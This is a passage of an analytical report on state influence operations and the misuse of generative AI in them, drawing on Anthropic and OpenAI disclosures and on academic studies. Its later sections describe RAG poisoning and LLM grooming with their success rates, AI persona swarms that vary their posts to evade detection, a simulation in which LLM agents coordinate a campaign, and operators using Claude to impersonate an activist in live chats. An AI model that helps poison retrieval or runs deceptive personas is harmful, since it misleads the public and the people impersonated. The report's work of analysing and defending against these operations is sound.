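The number of investigators changes too. The United States has closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda (DiResta, 2026, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*). Before the 2026 midterms, state officials and companies said they were getting less help from the federal government (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*). If American agencies report fewer operations in the next few years, it may be because fewer people are looking for them.

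### Doppelganger and Spamouflage

Doppelganger began in 2022 and copied the websites of well-known newspapers. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor with a little over 100 staff, ran it with another firm, Struktura. The two firms registered web addresses that looked like those of *Der Spiegel* or *The Washington Post* but had a different ending. Each copied page carried one invented story, while its other links led to the real newspaper. Staff then linked to the fake story in social media comments. Between 20 and 25 employees followed the news in the target countries to find divisive subjects, such as heating costs in Germany.

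These details come from about 3,000 internal files leaked to journalists in 2024. The historian Thomas Rid, who studied the files, calls the operation's own reach tiny in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). During the Cold War, Soviet officers tried to get forgeries into real newspapers, which already had readers. Doppelganger instead imitated newspapers' websites, and the newspapers' readers kept going to the real addresses. It had to draw visitors through Facebook advertisements and comments from accounts with few followers, and platforms kept deleting its accounts.

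The agency had little reason to care, because it worked for the Russian presidential administration, and Rid argues that this client was its most important audience. One of its spreadsheets listed 163 press reports about its work, and a promotional video for the Kremlin opened with the boast that Western investigators had exposed the operation and given it a name. Shapiro likewise says that the performance measures Russian operators use exaggerate their impact.

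Rid concludes that Western alarm made Doppelganger effective. This is partly right, because the coverage helped the agency sell its services and probably made people more anxious about Russian influence. But coverage of a fake article doesn't mean that people believed it, and most of these reports identified the articles as fake.

Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network that Graphika named in 2019, relied on volume. It mixed political posts with large amounts of spam, praised the Chinese government and attacked its critics, such as the protesters in Hong Kong. In 2023 Meta linked it to Chinese law enforcement, removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and found traces of the network on more than 50 platforms. About 560,000 accounts followed its Facebook pages, but Meta thought the operators had probably bought many of these pages from spammers, with fake followers already attached.

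Zhang reports that in a Chinese operation Twitter disclosed in 2020, 23,750 core accounts wrote the posts and about 150,000 others amplified them. A post could therefore collect thousands of likes without a single real reader. Google removed more than 50,000 Spamouflage channels, blogs and other items in 2022. It reported that most of the YouTube channels had no subscribers and over 80% of the videos had fewer than 100 views.

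Some operations can work without anyone reading their posts. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that the Chinese government flooded the site's search results with pornography during political unrest to keep people in China from finding news. He said the government had 5 to 10 million old accounts for this purpose. The best measure of such an operation would be how many people gave up looking for the news, but nobody seems to have estimated that number.

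### The arithmetic of reach

For an operation that does want to persuade people, a rough estimate of its effect is:

minds changed = real viewers × average effect

| Real viewers | Average effect | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 point | 20 |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 point | 10,000 |

A 10-point effect is implausibly large for a post that people scroll past. Even with that effect, an operator would need 50 posts, each reaching 2,000 new viewers, to match one post that reaches a million people with a 1-point effect. A small operation therefore usually has more to gain from finding a larger audience than from writing better posts.

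A post changes fewer minds if most of the people who see it already agree with it. Suppose a million people see a post, 80% of them already agree with it, and it convinces 1% of the rest. It then changes 2,000 minds, instead of the 10,000 it would change if nobody had agreed beforehand. On Twitter, most people who saw the IRA's posts already agreed with them. The posts might still have made these people more likely to vote or to share the posts, but Eady and colleagues found no sign that they helped Trump.

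### Borrowing an audience

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University describe a method they call "narrative laundering" in *Infektion's Evolution* (2023). Operators first place an invented story on an obscure website or account. They then pay influencers, or use other accounts they control, to pass it to a community that is likely to believe it. Finally, real people repeat it without knowing where it came from. The KGB spread its false story about AIDS in much the same way, through an Indian newspaper and an East German scientist, but took years to do it.

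Storm-1516 uses this method. The Russian operation planted stories claiming that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought a villa in Egypt and that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. It designs its stories for particular audiences. Lawfare describes a short video for Trump's supporters that showed masked men in uniforms without unit badges, with no landmarks in view, so viewers had little to check.

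Rid thinks Russian operators mostly amplify existing themes, and says the story about Zelenskyy's circle buying yachts doesn't seem to have started with them. Warren's counts suggest that it did. In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, he says almost no posts about Zelenskyy mentioned a yacht in the weeks before the planted story appeared. The operators probably invented the yacht story but relied on an existing belief that Ukraine's government was corrupt.

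The planted stories made up 8% of discussion about Zelenskyy, which suggests that the method can work. But the EEAS says that Storm-1516's AI-generated videos are easy to recognise as fake and get little engagement. The Clemson study covered eleven well-documented stories, and stories that spread widely are more likely to be well documented. The 8% may therefore reflect only the operation's successes, and most of its output may fail.

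Hiring established influencers is expensive. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid well-known American commentators. The company's videos had received more than 16 million views on YouTube, which works out to about 60 cents per view. That is at least forty times what Ali and colleagues paid to show a political advertisement on Facebook, although people probably watch a video they chose more attentively than an advertisement. The commentators said they had not known about the Russian money. They already had large audiences and strong opinions, so they might have said much the same things without it.

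State broadcasters have their own audiences and far more money than covert operations. According to the EEAS, Russia's 2026 budget gives state-controlled media 146.3 billion roubles, or about €1.56 billion. This is around a hundred times the IRA's yearly rate of spending in 2016, but much of it pays for programmes watched in Russia. Fewer people abroad trust the broadcasters because they are known to be connected to the Kremlin, which is one reason to use covert outlets. Maitland and Lee found that in 2025 covert Russian operations overtook official media as the main source of false claims about the war.

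A domestic politician can give a story both reach and credibility. In December 2023 the Republican senator Thom Tillis told CNN that some people opposed aid to Ukraine because they thought the money would be spent on yachts. The yacht story had evidently reached the debate in Congress. But many Republicans already opposed the aid for other reasons, and Congress passed it the following April. The leaked files don't help identify such successes. The Social Design Agency sometimes claimed credit when American politicians said things that suited it, but Rid found its evidence too poor to accept.

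### The 2026 midterms

US intelligence agencies concluded that the Kremlin had authorised a new online campaign before the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. In September an operation known as Matryoshka or Overload released videos that imitated CNN, the BBC and other news organisations. The videos accused Democratic Senate candidates of corruption and antisemitism. American officials thought the campaign was less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones.

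Storm-1516 found a larger audience in October. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate that first appeared on a month-old X account with few followers. Fifteen suspected bots shared them immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then sent it to politicians and journalists in replies. The video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. X suspended the original account and one of the large ones the next day.

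Only voters in the candidate's state could act on the video at the polls. Suppose all 857,000 views came from different Americans, spread evenly across the country, and the state had 3% of the US population. About 26,000 people there would have seen the video, and a 1-point effect would have changed about 260 minds. The true number of viewers was probably lower, since people can watch a video twice and bots can add views. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) reports that *Bloomberg* found signs of inflated view counts on Matryoshka's videos.

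The Democrats won both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted, according to *After the Vote*, Open Measures' study of social media around the election. They might have done slightly better still without the Russian campaign, so the result doesn't prove that the campaign had no effect. Open Measures also found many rumours of election fraud, which lost momentum after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. It did not estimate how many of the rumours came from abroad.

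US intelligence agencies had not published an assessment of the foreign operations by early December. The public version of their report on the 2022 midterms did not come out until December 2023. Their classified review of the 2024 election found no evidence that a foreign country had successfully interfered, according to *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). But American officials often use "interference" to mean tampering with voting or counting, and "influence" to mean attempts to change opinion. In their public reports on the 2016 and 2020 elections, the agencies said they had not assessed whether foreign operations affected the outcome.

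## What has generative AI changed in how operations are run?

Generative AI has made influence operations cheaper and quicker to run, but few of them have gained an audience through it. Operators use it to write and translate, and for office work like planning campaigns and reporting to superiors. The recent operations that spread furthest used older means, such as a radio station, established news sites, or local staff who did not know whom they worked for.

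### The predictions of 2023

A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) predicted how language models would change influence operations. The researchers, from Georgetown University, Stanford and OpenAI, made predictions about the people who run operations (actors), how the operations work (behaviour) and the material they publish (content).

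| Area | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More people and groups run operations | Likely, but nobody has a full count |
| Actors | Firms for hire become more important | Many documented cases, though such firms were already common |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow in scale | True of websites, but not of posts on X |
| Behaviour | Existing work becomes more efficient | True |
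| Behaviour | New tactics appear, such as live conversations run by a chatbot | A few cases |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | True in experiments, but much of what operators publish is still crude |
| Content | Operations become harder to discover | Unknown |

The prediction about efficiency has the best support. Anthropic describes one person in rural Bangladesh who used a program to send requests to Claude automatically. Each run produced 15 headlines, three full fake news stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The stories favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and provided material for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy. The operator made at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for them.

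For comparison, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the Internet Research Agency's output in 2016 at almost 1,000 items a week from a staff of 400, or 2.5 items per person. That understates each writer's output, because many employees worked on other projects or did jobs other than writing. Even if the 80 or so people on the American project wrote everything, they averaged about 12 items a week each. The Bangladeshi program produced more than that in one run, although a headline takes less work than a post.

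It is harder to say whether more people now run operations. Jacob Shapiro found that only Russia and China were still starting new covert campaigns abroad in 2023, but that is too early to show much effect from AI. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, says that generative AI has cut the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services. Alethea has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Bangladeshi case and several others fit it.

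Nobody can check the last prediction, because nobody has records of the operations that investigators missed. AI has also given investigators a new source of evidence, since the company that runs a chatbot can see what its users ask for. A Russian operation was discovered in 2026 because its staff used ChatGPT to write their promotional posts.

### A Russia-linked site before and after AI

Most cases show an operation only after it has adopted AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) instead compares articles that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published before and after it began using generative AI.

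After the change, the site produced more disinformation and covered a broader range of subjects. The researchers also had people judge articles from both periods in a survey experiment, and the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

The study has no comparison site. Extra money or staff from the site's backers in the same months could also have raised output, and Wack and colleagues say only that the shift in volume and breadth coincided with the use of AI. This problem affects the persuasiveness result less, though the two sets of articles also covered different news.

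*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) compared real articles from foreign propaganda campaigns with versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among Americans who read neither version, 24.4% agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals when a person improved the instructions or removed the weakest articles. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so writing ability no longer limits operators.

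More articles don't necessarily bring more readers. If a site doubles its output and the same 2,000 people visit, each article may get half as many readers.

The savings also have a limit:

fall in total cost = writing's share of the budget × fall in the cost of writing

If writing takes 30% of an operation's budget and AI makes it 90% cheaper, the total cost falls by 27%. The operator still has to pay for accounts, advertising and people who know the target country. For a one-person operation that consists almost entirely of writing, the saving is a much larger share of the budget, which may be why AI seems to have helped small operators most.

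### Where AI enters the work

AI companies can see an operation while its staff are still preparing, whereas platforms such as Facebook usually see it once it has begun to post. The examples below come from Anthropic, except the last, which comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

| Task | What operators used AI for |
|---|---|
| Planning | Iranian state propaganda institutions produced doctrine manuals, a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral |
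| Targeting | People working for an exiled Iranian opposition group sorted individuals inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history |
| Writing | A Kenyan operator ordered posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like the views of ordinary citizens |
| Translation | The Iranian institutions worked in six languages and planned to use 20 |
| Personas | The exiled group made talking avatars that posed as average Iranians |
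| Internal reporting | Staff at a Chinese contractor polished reports on their own work |

A covert operation has staff to manage and a client or superior to satisfy, which creates office work that is easy to overlook because the public never sees it. According to Anthropic, without generative AI some of the planning documents would have required a fully staffed office.

The exiled group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, also came closest to the predicted new tactics. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that an AI was involved. The operators also analysed 51,944 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. Chatbots can change minds in experiments, and a message that appears to come from a trusted acquaintance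 should be more persuasive than one from a stranger's bot. No one has measured the effect of these conversations.

Such cases are still unusual. In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that the people it had banned, most of them hackers and scammers, were adding AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it, according to CyberScoop. That was probably less true a year later. The Bangladeshi operation could hardly have existed without a language model, and the Mojahedin's operators shared an AI agent whose stored instructions let it keep producing content without a person directing each session.

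### Influence for sale

Several of the operators were private companies. Influence-as-a-service gives clients a capability they could not build themselves and lets them deny involvement. AI suits the business because a firm can serve another client, even one with opposite politics, by changing the model's instructions instead of hiring new writers.

The French advertising agency LKM Company registered the addresses of its roughly 70 invented news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. It then used Claude to write original articles or rewrite real journalists' reports to suit each site's country and politics. The agency could turn one report into two articles with opposite slants, or add a political angle to a story that had none. The articles appeared under the names of invented reporters.

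The network published 8,913 articles, about 127 per site. Anthropic noticed the coordination on 11 September 2025, when several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. The sites ran 318 articles on Congo, mostly favourable to its government, and most of the fake accounts that first followed the network posed as Congolese. Anthropic suspects that a client had a stake in the conflict but could not identify one. Articles on Congo made up less than 4% of the total, so whoever paid for them was probably not the only customer.

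Some people may have read the articles despite the lack of visible engagement. The agency wrote them partly to raise its sites in search results, and someone who arrives from a search engine may not leave a like or comment. However, there is no evidence of such readers.

Developers at BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, used Claude to build the Turkish platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to look for tensions over race, religion and royalty in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, which republished Russian and Chinese state media as if it were independent Malaysian reporting. Other parts of the system produced files of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society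 groups.

The targeting was much more detailed than the firm could use. If it had divided its accounts evenly, each constituency would have had four or five, and posts on X are not confined to one constituency. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, the same as LKM's.

The firm's sales material described a "military-grade" system, and its dashboards displayed the likes and views that its own fake accounts had generated. These figures ran into the millions for one senior official's account. A client who saw only the dashboard could easily mistake them for public support. AI makes it cheaper to produce impressive figures, so some of the growth in output may help firms sell their services rather than persuade the public, as with Doppelganger. BBS also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

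OpenAI's June 2026 report describes a similar business in China. Staff at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments had ChatGPT write comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising American electricity bills. A second group of Chinese accounts criticised American tariffs and was linked to a network that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign a Category One and found no sign that the data centre campaign had spread beyond its own activity. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, since it was one of the targets and needs data centres. Many Americans had complained on their own about data centres raising electricity bills, and the complaint is no less legitimate because Chinese accounts repeated it.

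### A radio station, a think tank and seven invented journalists

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude for much the same tasks as LKM, but reached a real audience. The operator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that attacked France and supported Russia and the government. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the material every day on 98.9 FM, and Telegram channels and local news outlets then repeated it. The operator also arranged for the national broadcaster to run some of it in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

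Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force. Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017, according to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. The audience therefore came from the station, which existed years before Claude was available. Claude let one person do the work of a newsroom and its personnel department. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored the staff's articles for their politics, and recommended whom to keep. It refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them.

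Anthropic rated the operation a Category Four and says its widest-reaching cases all relied on state media. In another case, a Russian state media employee used Claude to prepare captions and scripts for live television. None of this shows how many people listened or what they came to believe.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One report on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to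 spread pro-Kremlin content* that some of the researchers said they had no connection with the institute.

ChatGPT wrote only posts and comments, most of which promoted the site. The institute based its claim to authority on copying, which doesn't require AI. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Most of its posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

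Two operations that OpenAI exposed that October scored higher. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls one of them Dark Clark. It ran a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. The local staff did real research and apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and usually did not use it to create campaign material.

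They did use generative AI for some forged documents and for scripts for fake recordings. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, they released a recording in which a supposed water company employee said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) treats such denials as a sign that a story has become too big for the authorities to ignore, and OpenAI rated the operation a Category Five, its highest rating so far. But a government has good reason to deny a rumour about water during a crisis even if few people have heard it. The denial shows that officials noticed the recording, but not how many people believed it.

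The other operation, from Iran, invented seven journalists who offered articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, ran almost 100 of the articles, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operation used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitches to editors. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, and the operation's own social media comments also drew little response.

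| Operation | Main route to an audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tariff campaign | Fake accounts on X | One |
| LKM | New websites and fake accounts on X | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Fake accounts on X and a new website | Two |
| Burke Institute | New website, Telegram channels and social media | Three (lower end) |
| Iranian journalists | Real news outlets | Four |
| Radio Lengo Songo | An established radio station | Four |
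| Social Research Center | A front organisation, forgeries and fake recordings | Five |

The ratings are more closely related to how an operation reached its audience than to how much AI it used. LKM, which relied on AI for nearly everything it published, scored below the Burke Institute, which used it for little more than promotion. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and the scale gives higher ratings to operations that get material into the established media. Still, OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about the two October operations. In a passage that Antoniuk quotes, it says they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier.

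### Is the material crude or polished?

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the analysis company Graphika, reviewed nine campaigns and found that AI had increased their speed and scale while quality stayed low. Video presenters' lips were out of sync with their words. CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left its instructions to the AI in published articles. A Chinese network tried to hide that its articles came from the state broadcaster CGTN but left the CGTN logo on some images.

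Most of these campaigns had little visible engagement, but there is some evidence of wider reach. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. The researchers doubt that this reflects real interest, because some videos had no comments and some comments seemed fake. Their doubt is reasonable, though people also watch videos without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report minimal engagement with CopyCop's posts but also cite a French government agency that found very high visibility. Both findings could be true if most posts get little engagement and a few spread widely.

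*More Sophistication, Less Slop* (2026), by the contractor Two Six Technologies, reaches a different conclusion about quality. The company trained software to find fake or automated accounts on X that promote Russia or China, and compared their activity in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found 5,000 to 11,000 active accounts for each country in each year.

The number of posts fell by half over the period. The share of original posts with an image more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China ones. Pro-Russia accounts used a median of six languages, up from two. Two Six concludes that operators are probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to make more of them. These changes are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't prove that operators used AI or that the posts became more convincing.

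Graphika's study covered websites and video as well as social media, and ended in 2025. Two Six studied only X and only accounts that persist over time, so it would have missed accounts that operators create for a single story and then abandon. An operator could easily be publishing large numbers of low-quality articles on the web while running fewer and better accounts on X. Graphika also chose well-documented campaigns, which may be well documented because their operators were careless.

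They largely agree on audience. Two Six Technologies found that the typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russia accounts a year were exceptions. They had tens of thousands of followers, averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, and wrote much of the material that the other accounts repeated.

Even these exceptions are uncertain. Two Six gives its software's precision as 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts it flags is flagged by mistake, which would be 700 out of 5,000. Some of the 15 popular accounts could belong to real people who support Russia, unless analysts checked each one separately.

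### What the GoLaxy files claim

GoLaxy, a Chinese company, is the main reason to think that something more advanced may exist. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from the company. In an interview with Lawfare, they explained that, according to the files, its "Smart Propaganda System" gathers millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates lasting personas. The personas are supposed to adapt their messages to their audience. The company had profiles of more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders, in addition to the 117 members of Congress.

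The files also suggest that GoLaxy used its personas against opponents of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law and before Taiwan's January 2024 election. Axios could not verify the documents, which the researchers had not made public, and GoLaxy denies the claims.

The dates are also a problem for the more dramatic versions of the story. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connects the system to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese election and more than four years after the Hong Kong law. GoLaxy may have run both campaigns with older tools, but those campaigns can't be examples of what its system does with R1. Some of the files may also describe what the company hoped to sell, and BBS's sales material shows that such descriptions can be far from actual results.

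In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of Graphika wrote that they had not seen compelling evidence of a campaign of the kind the files describe. Their failure to find one carries some weight because Graphika looks for such campaigns professionally. But it is weaker evidence than it would be for a spam network, since a system that worked as advertised would be harder to spot. The profiles seem the most believable of the files' claims, because compiling them takes only public information and a language model.

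### What the AI companies cannot see

Anthropic says it can't directly see an operation after it goes live, and then depends on public sources and on what other companies share. For example, it could not find all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi videos or confirm how much real engagement the Mojahedin's accounts attracted. An AI company may also see only part of the work. The Bangladeshi operator probably used Claude's image descriptions with another company's model, and OpenAI's models did not write the Burke Institute's articles.

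Open-weight models leave a larger gap. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so no company can see the requests or ban the user. OpenAI reports that China's strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models of this kind, but it does not know why the operators in its June report used ChatGPT instead. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading commercial ones and write well enough for any task in this section. Well-funded state operations have good reason to use them, so the published cases may overrepresent contractors and amateurs.

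The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical misuse, which probably makes the use of AI look more inventive than it usually is. But both companies stop many operations early, so their reports show less success than those operations might otherwise have had.

Graphika and Two Six start from published material, so they can find an operation whichever model it used. Their finding that few people engage with these operations is therefore also good evidence about operations that use open-weight models, at least for websites and social media posts. They would probably miss an operation run through private messages, like the one that impersonated the Iranian activist.

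## Can AI personas fake public agreement, and can planted pages steer chatbots?

An operator who can't win an argument may still be able to change what people think others believe, or what they find when they look something up. Experiments show that people follow an apparent majority, but large-scale fake majorities made up of AI personas are still mostly a forecast. Planted web pages already get into chatbots' answers, mainly on subjects that few reliable sources have covered.

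### From botnets to AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define an AI swarm as a set of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adjust in real time to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

Operators of older botnets mostly scheduled near-identical posts and had the accounts like and share one another's posts so that a platform's algorithm would show them to more people. Investigators catch such networks by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. An AI persona in a swarm might post about football in a local group for months before mentioning an election, and the personas would all word their posts differently.

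Schroeder and colleagues attribute the poor results of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 tweets partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. But cheaper and faster posting alone would not have changed the agency's Twitter audience, most of whom already agreed with it. To change more minds, a swarm of AI personas would have to reach people who didn't already agree. Schroeder and colleagues think the personas could win followers in new communities by mapping social networks and tailoring their approach to each community, but this is a forecast.

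They also suggest that swarms may run millions of small experiments and spread whichever messages do best. That would take an enormous audience. To reliably detect that one message gets clicks from 2% of viewers and another from 1%, an operator has to show each message to about 2,300 people. A million such tests, each with its own viewers, would need more than four billion views. Clicks also don't show that anyone changed their mind.

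Some operations already have a few of the five features. The Mojahedin's AI agent worked from stored instructions and held live conversations, but in the name of one real activist rather than as a crowd. GoLaxy's leaked files describe something close to a full swarm, but they are weak evidence that one exists.

### Why apparent agreement persuades

It is often sensible to trust a majority. Suppose someone has no idea whether a claim is true, and each person they ask is right 60% of the time. If n people answer independently and all agree, then:

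odds that they are right = (0.6 / 0.4)ⁿ

If people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time, three who agree are right 77% of the time, and ten who agree are right 98% of the time. If one operator runs all ten accounts, their agreement is worth no more than a single opinion, and it is worth nothing if the operator would have made the same claim whether or not it was true. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of AI personas exploits people's tendency to count each persona as a separate witness.

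Experiments support the idea that apparent agreement can sway people. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the students went along only about a quarter as often. This makes it harder for an operator to fake agreement on a public platform, where someone usually disagrees.

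Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested fake approval more directly in a 2013 study. They gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single false upvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote those comments, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers cancelled them out. The experiment measured how people voted but did not measure what they believed.

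Beliefs about the majority can also affect more important decisions. In Riyadh, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. These men already held the opinion, so a false majority might be better at getting people to voice or hide an opinion than at giving them a new one.

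An operator would also need a lot of personas. In a 2018 experiment that Schroeder and colleagues cite, Damon Centola and others had groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a stranger's face, then added people who insisted on a different name. The rest of the group tended to switch once the newcomers made up about a quarter of it. To reach a quarter of a community with 300 real members, an operator needs 100 personas, which is easily affordable. On a platform with 100 million users, the operator would need 33 million. Political opinions should be harder to change than the names, since the participants had no attachment to any name and earned money by agreeing.

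### AI agents that coordinate in a simulation

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether AI agents can organise a campaign without human direction. They simulated a social network of 50 LLM agents. Ten were instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts; half were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers varied the information available to the ten campaigners and ran each version three times.

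| What the campaigners knew | Share of their reposts that went to one another | Reposts by ordinary agents, per campaign post |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 82% | 0.75 |
| The goal and who their teammates were | 96% | 1.02 |
| The same, with regular votes on strategy | 94% | 1.19 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as letting them hold meetings. An operator may therefore need only a very simple setup to get personas to support one another.

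The simulation is weak evidence about influence on people, because the audience was also language models. The campaigners also made up a fifth of the population, far more than any operation could expect on a real platform. When they coordinated better, they got more reposts but didn't reach a more varied audience.

The results count against one part of the swarm argument. On a scale where 1 means identical, the campaigners' posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents. Investigators already look for posts that similar. Orlando and colleagues had not told the agents to vary their writing, so a careful operator could probably make the posts less alike, though the agents might then coordinate less well.

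### Which harms are forecasts?

Nearly all the harms that Schroeder and colleagues say swarms could cause are forecasts. Swarms could make a fringe view seem popular with both left and right, or give each community its own version of events. They could drown critics in abuse that looks spontaneous. If people came to assume that most accounts were fake, they might retreat to private groups or listen only to celebrities. In the most extreme case, months of coordinated posts casting doubt on courts and election officials would make voters willing to accept a postponed election.

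Harassment is the most plausible of these predictions, because the target only has to see the messages, even if nobody believes them. The postponed election depends on many steps, each of which could fail. General distrust could grow even without swarms, since people who have heard of them can dismiss real opponents as bots. Schroeder and colleagues also mention opposing trends, such as greater reliance on professional journalism.

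### How a planted page gets into an answer

A web page can affect a chatbot in two ways. The first is through training. Much of the training text comes from the web, so a model may learn a false claim that appears there often enough. Researchers call planting text for models to learn "LLM grooming". It is slow because the text has no effect until a developer trains a new model. Developers can also remove the text before training.

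The other way planted pages can steer chatbots is through live search. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and read the pages they find along with the user's question, so a new page can affect answers as soon as the search finds it. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved documents. In *Poisoning the Well*, Salesforce, a company that sells AI agents, reports that planted pages produced the attacker's answer to about 80% of queries in controlled tests. When the planted pages competed with more than 100,000 clean documents, the figure was nearly 25%.

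The best evidence for the training route concerns governments that control the press, not covert websites. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text for passages that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

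Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, extra training on articles the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect.

Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text, which probably made its answers easier to change. The Chinese government also shapes much of what anyone can publish in Chinese, whereas a covert network writing in English competes with far more text. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. Their study shows that state-written text can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show that a covert operation has done so.

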